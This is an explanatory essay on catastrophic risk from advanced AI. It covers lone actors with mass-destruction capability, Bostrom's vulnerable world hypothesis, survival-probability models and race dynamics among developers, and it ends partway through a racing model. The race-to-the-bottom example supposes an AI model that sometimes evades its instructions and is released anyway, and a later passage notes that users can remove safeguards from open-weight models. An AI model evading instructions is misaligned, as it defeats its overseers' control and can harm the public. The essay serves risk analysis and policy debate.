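# Catastrophic risk from an uncoordinated transition to advanced AI, including lone actors able to destroy life

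## What an uncoordinated transition means, and where the worry came from

In an uncoordinated transition to advanced AI, many companies and states build increasingly capable systems without shared rules on how fast to proceed, how safe a system must be before release, or who may use it. Some writers think such a transition would probably end in catastrophe, even if no one in charge intends harm. Their argument assumes that powerful tools reach a great many people and that the makers of those tools compete.

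The description fits the present fairly well. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, identifies 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, setting out how they will manage risks as their models improve. Most measures of this kind were still voluntary in February 2026, so each developer largely wrote its own rules, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of the measures into law.

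### Three routes to disaster

The most vivid route to catastrophe is deliberate destruction by a lone actor, meaning one person or a very small group without the backing of a state. For example, a trained biologist who decides that there are too many people on Earth could release a contagious, lethal disease, not caring who catches it. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), an article written with the psychologist Steven Pinker, the astronomer Martin Rees called such a person the real nightmare. Governments, and even terrorist groups with specific aims, hesitate to use a weapon whose spread they cannot predict, but someone with no aim beyond the deaths does not have that reason to hesitate.

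Reckless competition among developers can cause deaths even if no one wants them. Suppose two companies are each close to releasing a new AI model. One has seen signs that its model sometimes evades instructions, and its engineers want three more months of tests. Then the company hears that its rival will launch on Monday, so it launches the Friday before, and the model does damage that nobody at either company wanted. Bengio and colleagues define this pattern as a "race to the bottom", in which competition drives each party to cut safety precautions step by step to gain an advantage.

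The last route has no single culprit and perhaps no single date. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposed an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions weaken markets, institutions and public trust until a modest shock causes a collapse that society cannot reverse. Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, gave an example. People blame AI for heavy job losses and turn against it. Data-centre construction slows, computing power runs short, and companies reserve it for their richest clients. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but far from catastrophic, and the American government panics and withdraws new models from general use. Development continues in secret, China starts its own secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a brief lead and is tempted to strike first. Barak, a computer scientist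 with ties to Harvard and OpenAI, guesses that if the transition goes badly, it will do so in a muddled way like this.

Slow damage and sudden breakdown can be hard to tell apart in a scenario like that. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes them by whether there is a trigger. In a "decisive" systemic failure, an identifiable incident makes connected systems fail, as when AI programs destabilize a financial market by reacting to one another. An accumulative failure has no such incident and ends in gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control of their own affairs. Kasirzadeh's version falls between the two because the harms build slowly but a trigger still causes the final breakdown.

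The distinction between the routes matters because they depend on different people. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which gave the debate much of its vocabulary, the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that only someone with very unusual values would choose to unleash a doomsday disease, so the danger comes from how many people could do it. With an arms race or a warming climate, ordinary motives such as fear, money and convenience are enough to cause disaster. Catching a few would-be killers would therefore not stop a race between companies, nor would a treaty to end that race stop a killer who already has what he needs. Remedies can also conflict. Barak notes that fear of misuse is a reason to restrict access to the best models, while fear of a small group seizing power is a reason to spread them widely.

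### Three sizes of disaster

People who argue about "catastrophe" are often picturing events that differ in size by a factor of a thousand or more.

A mass-casualty attack kills or injures thousands of people or, at worst, millions. Rees once bet publicly that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Pinker took the other side in 2017, for $400. Covid-19 then caused far more casualties than the bet required, but the terms excluded natural pandemics. The two men could not rule out a laboratory leak, so they agreed to postpone settling the bet.

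Bostrom's "devastation of civilization" is a much higher threshold than Rees's. He defines it as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. With about eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is 1.2 billion deaths. Covid-19 easily passed Rees's threshold but came nowhere near Bostrom's.

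The term "existential catastrophe" covers more than the end of human life or of all complex life. Kasirzadeh, following the philosopher Toby Ord, counts as existential both human extinction and an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive, so an existential catastrophe could leave billions of people alive under, say, a permanent tyranny. Human extinction also need not end other complex life, since a disease that killed every human would leave most animals and forests standing. Scenarios that end all complex life are rarer and stranger. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, confirmed this. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had shown a 1 per cent chance of ignition and settling the matter had required ten more years of study.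 The project's leaders might well have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first, in which case competition alone would have put all life at risk, without any lone actor.

We can learn little about catastrophes of one size from evidence about another. Proof that a single person could kill thousands would not show that one could wreck civilization, and a million deaths might still be possible even if no weapon could end all life. Bostrom chose the middle size because he wants to know whether the danger could justify drastic controls. He thinks that even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

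### From Russell to Bostrom

The worry is older than AI. On 28 November 1945, less than four months after Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell addressed the House of Lords. According to Hansard (1945), the official record of Parliament, he said atomic bombs were certain to become much more destructive and much cheaper. He expected something like the hydrogen bomb, seven years before anyone tested one. He also asked whether a scientific society can go on existing or must destroy itself, a general question he called simple but vital.

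Russell argued that "paper prohibitions" on the bomb would have no force, because a state seriously considering war would lose more by obeying them than by breaking them. He wanted an international body with the only atomic weapons and enough strength to fight a great power. Without one, he foresaw only a few survivors in outlying districts, too unscientific to build such weapons again. In this scenario governments devastate civilization but humanity survives, and lone actors play no part.

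Lone actors enter the discussion with Bill Joy, a founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine *Wired*, Joy (2000) argued that nuclear weapons require rare materials and closely guarded information, while genetics, nanotechnology (the building of machines at the scale of molecules) and robotics would require only knowledge. This would put "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" within reach of individuals. Organisms or machines made with these technologies could also copy themselves and keep spreading, whereas a bomb goes off only once. In the worst case, Joy feared for the whole biosphere.

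Joy also pointed out that governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, while corporations were developing these technologies for profit, under competitive pressure, with "no plan, no control, no brakes". His remedy was relinquishment, an agreement not to pursue certain knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally, and he admitted that verifying compliance would require companies and citizens to give up some privacy. His point about commerce looks stronger now than it did in 2000, but he also expected the breakthrough to self-copying molecular machines within about 20 years, and that date has passed without them.

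In his 2003 book, published as *Our Final Century* in Britain and *Our Final Hour* in the United States, Rees gave present civilization no better than an even chance of lasting to 2100. Sir Crispin Tickell quoted the figure in a review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, but said he had more faith in human ingenuity and good sense. Neither man could calculate such odds, and the figure is best read as a measure of how worried Rees was.

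In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, Rees (2003) imagined millions of people, each with a finger on the button of a doomsday machine, so that one person's madness or mistake would be enough to set it off. Joy had mentioned laboratory accidents, but Rees gave error the same weight as malice. He doubted that the world would ever reach that point, because he expected that millions of people would be able to cause harm on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks long before anyone could destroy everything. The accumulated damage from such disasters, and the knowledge that no one could prevent the next, might make society corrode and regress. The Independent's review of his book, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, found few remedies in it beyond a call to narrow the gap between rich and poor and to prepare for surveillance of a kind once confined to police states.

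Bostrom's 2019 paper turned these fears into a hypothesis that people could debate. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. He set a threshold for devastation and sorted the dangers by who would cause them and why. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

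### The terms of the argument

Joy thought the situation in 1945 was simpler, because nuclear technology split fairly cleanly into civil and military uses. Most of what worries people now is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge or tool can be used to protect or to harm. Experiments that alter influenza viruses are a standard example. Defenders say they help vaccine makers stay ahead of natural mutations, while critics fear that an altered virus could escape or be stolen. AI models are dual-use too, since one that finds flaws in software can help people fix them or break in.

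How far such a model spreads depends on who has its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and runs the model as a service, so it can refuse requests, watch for abuse and fix faults for everyone at once. Anybody can download, run and alter an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues write that this lets researchers study such models, poorer regions adapt them to their own languages, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines. But users can also remove the safeguards, the developer cannot see what they do, and no one can recall the copies. A thief who steals a closed model's weights gets everything an open release would have given him.

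Whether any of this makes disaster more likely depends partly on uplift, which is how much AI improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other help available. Suppose 2 in 100 untrained people could complete a task with a library and a search engine, and 3 in 100 could with an AI model. The uplift is one percentage point, a 50% increase. That would probably change nothing if five people tried, but it would mean about ten more successes if a thousand did. Bengio and colleagues use a related measure, marginal risk, which is how much releasing a particular model adds to the existing danger. They warn that a series of small increases can add up to a large one.

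The offence-defence balance is the relative advantage of attackers and defenders in a given field. Barak expects AI to favour defenders in computer security in the long run, because cheaper programming will let companies fix faults they used to leave alone, though attackers may adopt the tools sooner. He is less sure about biology. Attackers need materials and equipment as well as information, but defenders have to protect human bodies, which can't be updated the way software can.

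By December 2026 these concerns apply to AI models that already exist. They can carry long pieces of work from plan to result, including research that had defeated specialists for decades. In July, Barak pointed to an OpenAI model that had refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, with reasoning that filled 125 pages even in summary. By then, Anthropic's Mythos model had drawn wide attention to AI's abilities in computer security. Developers use their models to help build the next ones, and nearly a billion people were using ChatGPT. Freely downloadable models were also improving steadily, and Barak concluded from this that developers will not always be able to keep dangerous biological or chemical advice out of reach.

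People who take the danger seriously disagree about where most of it comes from and what to do about it. One view is that destruction may become so easy that governments will need far greater powers to prevent it. Another is that rivalry and disorder among AI developers are the larger danger. Some writers would restrict dangerous capabilities to vetted users for as long as possible. Others expect the capabilities to spread whatever anyone does, and would use the time before then to prepare society. Many people hold more than one of these views. The choice between them depends on what a lone actor could do and whether any would try, how long access can be limited, whether competing companies and states can keep an agreement, and whether the controls would be worse than the danger.

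## The view that destruction may become too easy for the world as it is governed

Bostrom compares human invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is an idea or a technology. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and many have been some shade of grey (partly harmful). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thinks this is due to luck rather than careful policy, and because nobody can un-invent a technology, one black ball would be enough to cause that destruction.

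### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

Nuclear physics is his main example of that luck. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Physicists later learned that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had taken only some glass, some metal and a battery.

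In that history Szilard has to keep his idea secret, but he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which spreads the secret. Suppose he convinces President Roosevelt, and the United States bans nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. Some of the students and professors who have lost their field guess the reason correctly. One of them tells a friend in order to show off, or publishes in protest at the ban. Even without a leak, scientists abroad make the same discovery. The government might then try to eliminate the ingredients, but it could never find every battery and shard of glass, and no modern economy can give up metal.

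Meanwhile, bombers begin destroying cities. Some are extortionists, some want revenge, and some just want to see what happens. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance, and the authorities may summarily execute anyone who has the forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until no one can build another bomb. Even then, people remember how to make one, and that knowledge becomes dangerous again as soon as someone relearns how to make glass and generate a current.

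The difficulty of obtaining fissile material, rather than the energy required, has kept nuclear bombs out of private hands. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale prices. Nobody in 1933 could have known that the material would be an obstacle.

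### The hypothesis in full

Bostrom's formal statement is that if technology keeps developing and the world stays in, or too close to, what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, devastation will at some point become "extremely likely." A vulnerable world could survive if it changed how it governs itself, so he is not predicting doom. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features.

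States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intervene reliably enough to make a crime virtually impossible, even one that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. Murders still happen, for example, although every government tries to stop them.

The world also has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve problems that require states to act together, especially when a state thinks its security is at stake.

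Finally, people and states have widely varying motives. Many act largely for money, power, status or comfort. A few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. His argument requires only that at least one such actor exists.

His threshold for devastation is far beyond anything in the twentieth century. Fifteen per cent of the population would die, more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. The economic threshold is a fall in output of more than half, lasting a decade. In the Great Depression, world output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less and had mostly recovered within a few years.

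### Four types of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is an example of a Type 1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Greater ease of use can make up for less destructive power, and vice versa. In "easy nukes", no single bomber could devastate civilization, but hundreds of people would each destroy a city without having to know of one another.

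Bostrom shows the trade-off with two cases that differ only in the weapon. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky device of a few kilotons. A well-funded terrorist group would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, so the world might not count as vulnerable. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same five people spend the year making a biological agent that kills billions in a single release. Bostrom thinks civilization would then probably last only a few years. If each small bomb killed 50,000 people, it would take 24,000 of them to kill 15 per cent of humanity (though the economy might collapse well before that), while one team with the biological agent would have to succeed only once. He thinks such teams are realistic, since both al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

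In a Type 2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike". During the Cold War, each superpower could hide missiles in submarines and hit back after an attack, so neither gained by attacking first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have come through fairly well and the other would have lost everything. Two governments that both preferred peace might then have rushed into war out of fear. In a footnote, Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligent machines in the same class, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

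In a Type 2b vulnerability, a great many people each do a little damage that adds up to devastation, so no powerful actor is needed. In the "worse global warming" scenario, emissions like ours heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. Bostrom also imagines an act that saves each person a fraction of a year's income but ruins civilization if half of humanity does it. He suspects that even a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt that many.

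Type 0 covers bad luck, where even careful and well-coordinated people would go ahead with a technology and turn out to be wrong. Physicists have made this kind of mistake. They calculated that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954, would yield 6 megatons and at most 8, but it yielded 15. The wartime worry about igniting the atmosphere fits Type 0 less clearly, because fear of Hitler might have pushed the project on regardless, which would make it Type 2a. Bostrom therefore prefers the example of "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment starts converting ordinary matter into an exotic form and destroys the planet. Analysts put the chance of this close to zero, but he points out that an analysis can contain a hidden error, as the Bravo calculation did.

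A recent survey on a similar scenario shows how little anyone can say about such risks. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) reports 20 experts' estimates of the chance that some technology, however advanced, could make empty space collapse, assuming that it is only provisionally stable. Eleven answered zero. The average was 18.8 per cent, so the other nine averaged about 42 per cent. They had in mind technologies such as a particle accelerator as wide as the Sun, which is far beyond the reach of any present laboratory, let alone one person.

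### The arithmetic of many actors

Bostrom thinks a Type 1 technology would almost certainly find someone to misuse it, because among enough people even a very rare motive will turn up. A short calculation shows how this works. Suppose N people are capable of an attack, each has a chance p of trying in any one year, and each attempt has a chance q of succeeding. One person gets through one year without a successful attack with probability 1 − pq. If they all act independently, N people get through t years with probability (1 − pq) multiplied by itself Nt times, which for small numbers is almost exactly exp(−Npqt). The chance of at least one success is what remains:

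1 − exp(−Npqt)

If a million people are capable of such destruction, each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, and each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, there will be an average of 0.1 successes a year, or one every ten years. The chance of at least one success is 63 per cent within ten years and 95 per cent within thirty. These inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows that a technology can lead to disaster even if 999,999 out of a million people would use it safely.

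Suppose that mental health care or counter-extremism work halves the number of people who would try. The ten-year risk drops substantially, from 63 to 39 per cent. The thirty-year risk drops only from 95 to 78 per cent, because halving the rate of attacks doubles the expected wait for one. The proportional reduction is greatest when few people are capable. With 10,000 capable people instead of a million, the ten-year risk is about 1 per cent, and halving the number willing to try cuts it to about half of 1 per cent.

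Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, far less than the fall from 63 to 39 per cent in our calculation. We assumed we knew that one successful attack would cause a catastrophe, so the only question was how soon it would come. Bostrom assumes that we do not know how destructive the technology will be, so we do not know how many attackers it would take to cause a catastrophe.

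Bostrom imagines that someone invents a way for an average person to kill at least a million people. He treats it as about equally likely that each successful attacker would kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Devastation, meaning 1.2 billion deaths, would take 1,200 successful attackers in the mildest case and 120, 12, two and one in the others. If the residual contains one person in a million, it has about 8,000 people, and if all of them succeed, every case ends in devastation. The same is true if 4,000 succeed, and if 1,000 do, only the mildest case falls short.

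He does not show how he gets 5 or 10 per cent, but one can get a figure in that range by assuming that the number of attackers needed lies between one and 8,000, with each tenfold step (one to ten, ten to a hundred and so on) equally likely. The range contains 3.9 steps. Halving the residual to 4,000 saves civilization only if the number needed lies between 4,000 and 8,000, which is 0.3 of a step, or about 8 per cent of the cases.

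The even spread across tenfold steps is an assumption that reflects ignorance, and it could be wrong. If dangerous technologies usually needed thousands of willing users to cause their worst damage, halving the residual would help a great deal. Bostrom also makes an exception for a technology's early years. If only the staff of a certain kind of laboratory could use it at first, screening job applicants more closely could noticeably reduce the danger and leave time for other measures.

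### Sotos's model of how long civilizations last

The physician John Sotos (2017) used almost the same formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* to estimate how long a civilization can survive once many of its members can end it. E is the number of people, groups or states with that ability, and P is the yearly chance that each of them uses it, on purpose or by accident. In his model, civilization ends at the first use. The chance of surviving y years is therefore (1 − P)^(Ey), and the median survival time is about 0.7/(EP) years.

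Sotos estimated E by searching PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, for authors who had published on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million names, about 180,000 of them on five or more papers. If each of those 180,000 people had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of ending civilization, the median survival time would be about 39 years, but it would be nearly 4,000 years if the chance were one in a billion. The result therefore depends almost entirely on P, which nobody has measured.

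The value for E is also poorly supported. Sotos means E to count only people who could carry out the whole attack. By that standard, he puts it at about two for nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though the designs are fairly well known. Publishing papers on genetics is a much weaker test. He admits that far fewer people engineer organisms, and the civilization-ending technique he has in mind is "yet-to-be-described". His calculation shows what would follow if such a technique became common knowledge among specialists, but it does not forecast that this will happen.

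Two of his results hold up better because they concern how the risk builds up over time. First, the median survival time can mislead planners. If 10,000 people were able to destroy their civilization and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so each year, half of all civilizations would last 700 years, but the risk of destruction would reach 1 per cent after about ten years, which may be too little time to develop a defence. Second, growth in the number of capable people shortens survival. If that number rises by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

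Sotos also argues that we cannot count on defences to catch up. Each defence may stop only one kind of attack, so a civilization could face a long series of different threats and be safe from each only after a dangerous interval. A defence also has to reach people in time to help, which for a new disease can require billions of doses. He grants that good defences would lower E, but his formula does not predict how fast they will come.

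### Are the actors independent?

Both calculations assume that each would-be attacker has a small, independent chance of success. But real attackers influence one another, live in the same society and have access to the same technology.

Attacks may cluster, most obviously through imitation. Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack by an individual, the idea would be on everyone's mind. If successful attacks still averaged one every ten years but always came in bunches of five, the chance of any attack in a given decade would fall from 63 to 18 per cent, but a decade with any attacks would have at least five. Bunching makes civilization more likely to survive if a single attack is enough to end it, but can make devastation more likely if that takes many attacks close together.

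Society also reacts to a first attack that falls short of catastrophe. Police look harder, suppliers check their customers and governments restrict what they had previously allowed, so later attempts become rarer or fail more often. Sotos leaves near misses out of his model, which is reasonable for a weapon that ends everything on first use but makes his formula too pessimistic for weapons that kill thousands.

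Sotos argues that if P varies around its average, civilizations will die sooner than he calculates. He is right about differences between people, since one determined person whose P is 1 ends civilization however harmless everyone else is. But some of the uncertainty is about factors that affect everyone at once, and this lowers the calculated risk. Suppose a feared technology has an even chance of working, and would produce 0.2 successes a year if it worked and none if it didn't. The average is 0.1 a year, but the ten-year risk is 43 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the rate were known to be 0.1, because there is an even chance that no success ever happens.

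Skill and motive may also be linked. The formula multiplies the number of capable people by an average willingness, but if the people most able to kill are unusually unlikely to want to, we can learn little from past attacks about what happens once skill stops mattering. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, raised this worry in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He described most individual attackers as disturbed and unpredictable, and thought the unskilled ones might have gained the most from AI. He also acknowledged evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated, so the link may be weak.

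If the link is strong, the effect could be large. For example, if 100,000 experts each had a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of attempting an attack, there would be one attempt a century on average. If a new tool gave the same ability to 900,000 other people, each with a one-in-a-million yearly chance, the number of capable people would grow tenfold, but the average number of attempts would grow about ninetyfold, to nearly one a year.

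The assumption of independence is therefore too pessimistic in some respects and too optimistic in others, so any particular percentage from the formula is unreliable. Even with these corrections, if the number of capable people rises a thousandfold, willingness or the chance of success has to fall about a thousandfold to keep the danger the same.

### Four routes to a stable world

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing what people want, policing individuals far more effectively, and governing relations between states far more effectively.

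He rejects a general halt to technology because it would require invention to stop almost everywhere, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does support selective restraint. For example, he would discourage research that makes uranium easier to enrich, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for bombs becoming easier to build.

Bostrom's general rule is differential technological development: slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up protective ones, especially those that reduce it. The rule makes sense even if every possible technology will arrive eventually, because the order still matters. A vaccine ready a year before a new disease is far more useful than one ready a year after it. Bostrom would speed up the monitoring of disease outbreaks and think hard before speeding up machines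 that make DNA. He also answers scientists who argue that someone else will make the discovery anyway. He says that their work would be a waste of time and money if it had no effect on when the discovery came, and that even a month's delay could matter if the world is in danger every month until a defence exists.

Bostrom admits that the rule has limits. We would have to guess a ball's colour before drawing it, so he adds to his metaphor that balls have textures, which give some clue. Delay also doesn't help for long if attack has a permanent advantage over defence. Nielsen sees a further difficulty in Bostrom's reliance on altruistic scientists and funders. Markets supply too little safety because it benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it, so Nielsen suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others.

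Changing what people want would do little against Type 1 vulnerabilities, for the reason Bostrom gives about halving the residual. It could do a lot against Type 2a, where only a few governments matter. He notes that "safe first strike" would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Against Type 2b it would help only at the margin. If people became twice as altruistic, so that they would resist a temptation worth 2 per cent of their income instead of 1 per cent, the change would prevent only the disasters in which the temptation lies between those two figures.

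More specific measures also have gaps. Secrecy cannot stop someone else from making the same discovery. Governments can restrict rare materials but not common ones, and punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Even if one laboratory is cautious, another may not be.

That leaves policing and global governance, the only two remedies Bostrom finds general enough. A state with extremely effective preventive policing could stop anyone who began to prepare an act of mass destruction, including people whom no threat would deter. His extreme example is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device that constantly films and listens. With effective global governance, an institution could order every state to give up a weapon and send inspectors to check that they had done so.

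Policing within states and cooperation between them cannot replace each other. States that control their citizens perfectly can still go to war, and Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars have depended on efficient modern governments. A treaty between states does not stop a lone killer. Some dangers would need both remedies. If one release of a disease could kill billions, a single country that refused to police its laboratories would leave everyone exposed. Even together, the two remedies would not prevent every disaster, since a Type 0 disaster is by definition one that well-coordinated people would still cause unknowingly.

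Bostrom also argues against waiting until a black ball appears. A laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger explain how to misuse it the next, while a surveillance system takes years to build. Cooperation between states can take even longer. Both superpowers knew throughout the Cold War that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of talks produced only limited disarmament. He mentions one success, the agreement that ended the use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

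Bostrom is more cautious about what to do now. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance or world government, which he considers serious but already familiar. He writes that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives us one more reason to strengthen both, and that this reason is only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable. His readers often miss this. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of Bostrom, complains that people misread him and says he calls for mass surveillance only if a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions. This slightly understates Bostrom's position, since he says civilization would need mass surveillance to have any general ability to handle Type 1 technologies, but the commenter is right that the claim is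 conditional.

### Does the urn contain a black ball?

If the strength of the case for drastic measures depends on how probable the hypothesis is, we need a rough idea of that probability. Bostrom leaves the question open and warns only against confidently denying the hypothesis.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post on an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) noted that many people in the technology industry believe small groups are becoming able to do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, aircraft or computers. He wrote that he had never seen data showing such a trend for any of them. He also quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago.

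Anders Sandberg, who had commented on Bostrom's paper before publication, found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. He plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon scored about the same per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large teams to support them.

One of Hanson's readers fairly objected to the cost comparison on the grounds that a thief does not pay what it cost to build a weapon. The same is true of anything that people can copy. A larger objection is that a black ball would be a sudden break, which past data would not reveal. A chart of the power of bombs up to 1944 would have given no warning of Hiroshima. So the lack of a trend is strong evidence against the claim that the danger from individuals has been growing steadily, but much weaker evidence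 against Bostrom, who never made that claim. Still, he has no direct evidence, and a hypothesis is hard to assess when no past record could count against it.

Hanson also objects to basing policy on unlikely but terrible scenarios. He fears that they make bad policy, just as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law". For every extreme scenario in which more government saves the world, someone can describe another in which it ruins the world, and nobody has a good way to compare them. Bostrom's paper does not remove this difficulty, because it sets out the case for more government in detail and postpones the case against it.

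If every ball in the urn has the same chance of being black, someone who keeps drawing will eventually get a black one. At 1 in 100 per draw, the chance of having drawn one is over 63 per cent after a hundred draws. In a forum discussion, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, one participant objected that some white balls make the remaining balls lighter in colour, just as a century of medical progress has made it harder for a person to start a pandemic. If the chance of a black ball instead started at 1 in 100 and halved with each draw, the total risk would never exceed 2 per cent, however long the drawing went on.

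In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Tabarrok (2022) similarly argues that broad, fast progress can make a black ball less likely. It might, but only if protective technologies arrive quickly enough, which Bostrom's principle of differential development is meant to ensure. Both sides agree that the order of inventions matters, but they disagree about whether a safe order will come about without deliberate effort.

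Another participant in the forum discussion thought the whole metaphor absurd, arguing that people understand the discoveries that lead up to an invention and have time to adjust. Nuclear weapons fit this only partly. Rutherford understood the earlier discoveries better than almost anyone, yet he dismissed nuclear energy in 1933, twelve years before Hiroshima. Nielsen adds that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, said of the atomic project, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives."

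Nielsen calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even under the semi-anarchic default condition. He describes it as a rough converse of Bostrom's claim and sees a continuum between the two. Both could be true, since a technology that repeatedly killed a fifth of humanity without ever killing everyone would make the world vulnerable by Bostrom's definition and friendly by Nielsen's.

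Nielsen believed in a friendly world for most of his life, and his notes largely explain why he has come to doubt it. He asks whether there could be "recipes for ruin", meaning simple and cheap instructions for causing catastrophe that are almost impossible to govern. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each under a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and once the inhabitants learned enough chemistry, one of them could start a fire that consumed everything in its path. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations. Even if they worked out, the example would show only that a civilization could be vulnerable without knowing it, not how likely this is on Earth.

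Nielsen thinks our survival so far is reassuring only about things that happen often in nature. Some people take it to show that there is no trivial way to destroy everything, because chance would have hit on it long ago. But the number of ways to arrange even water molecules is so vast that billions of years of random events have produced almost none of them, while a person who understands the subject can search in the right place. Nielsen also points out that whether a recipe for ruin works depends on the state of the world as well as the laws of physics. A germ that causes a pandemic in one population may do little in another that has immunity. This gives some support to the optimists, because it means that people can make a dangerous recipe harmless without suppressing it.

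Nielsen concludes that the vulnerable world hypothesis is not testable in the usual way. It covers every technology humanity might ever develop, in every combination, and a clear demonstration would come too late to use. We can still judge it more or less plausible as we learn more. The data series Hanson asked for would be some of the best evidence available. A steady rise in what small groups can do would be a reason to act early, although a flat trend would not rule out a sudden jump.

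## The view that rivalry and disorder among developers are the larger danger

AI developers could cause a disaster that none of them wants, a danger that would be missed by looking only at what small groups can do. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take the exchange to suggest that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do too. A company that slows down alone can expect a less careful one to overtake it, which is why Bostrom counts such a race as a Type 2a vulnerability.

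### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

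Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At enmity 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability. Call the leader's advantage Δ, its safety level s and the enmity e. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays when

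s − Δ > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > Δ/e.

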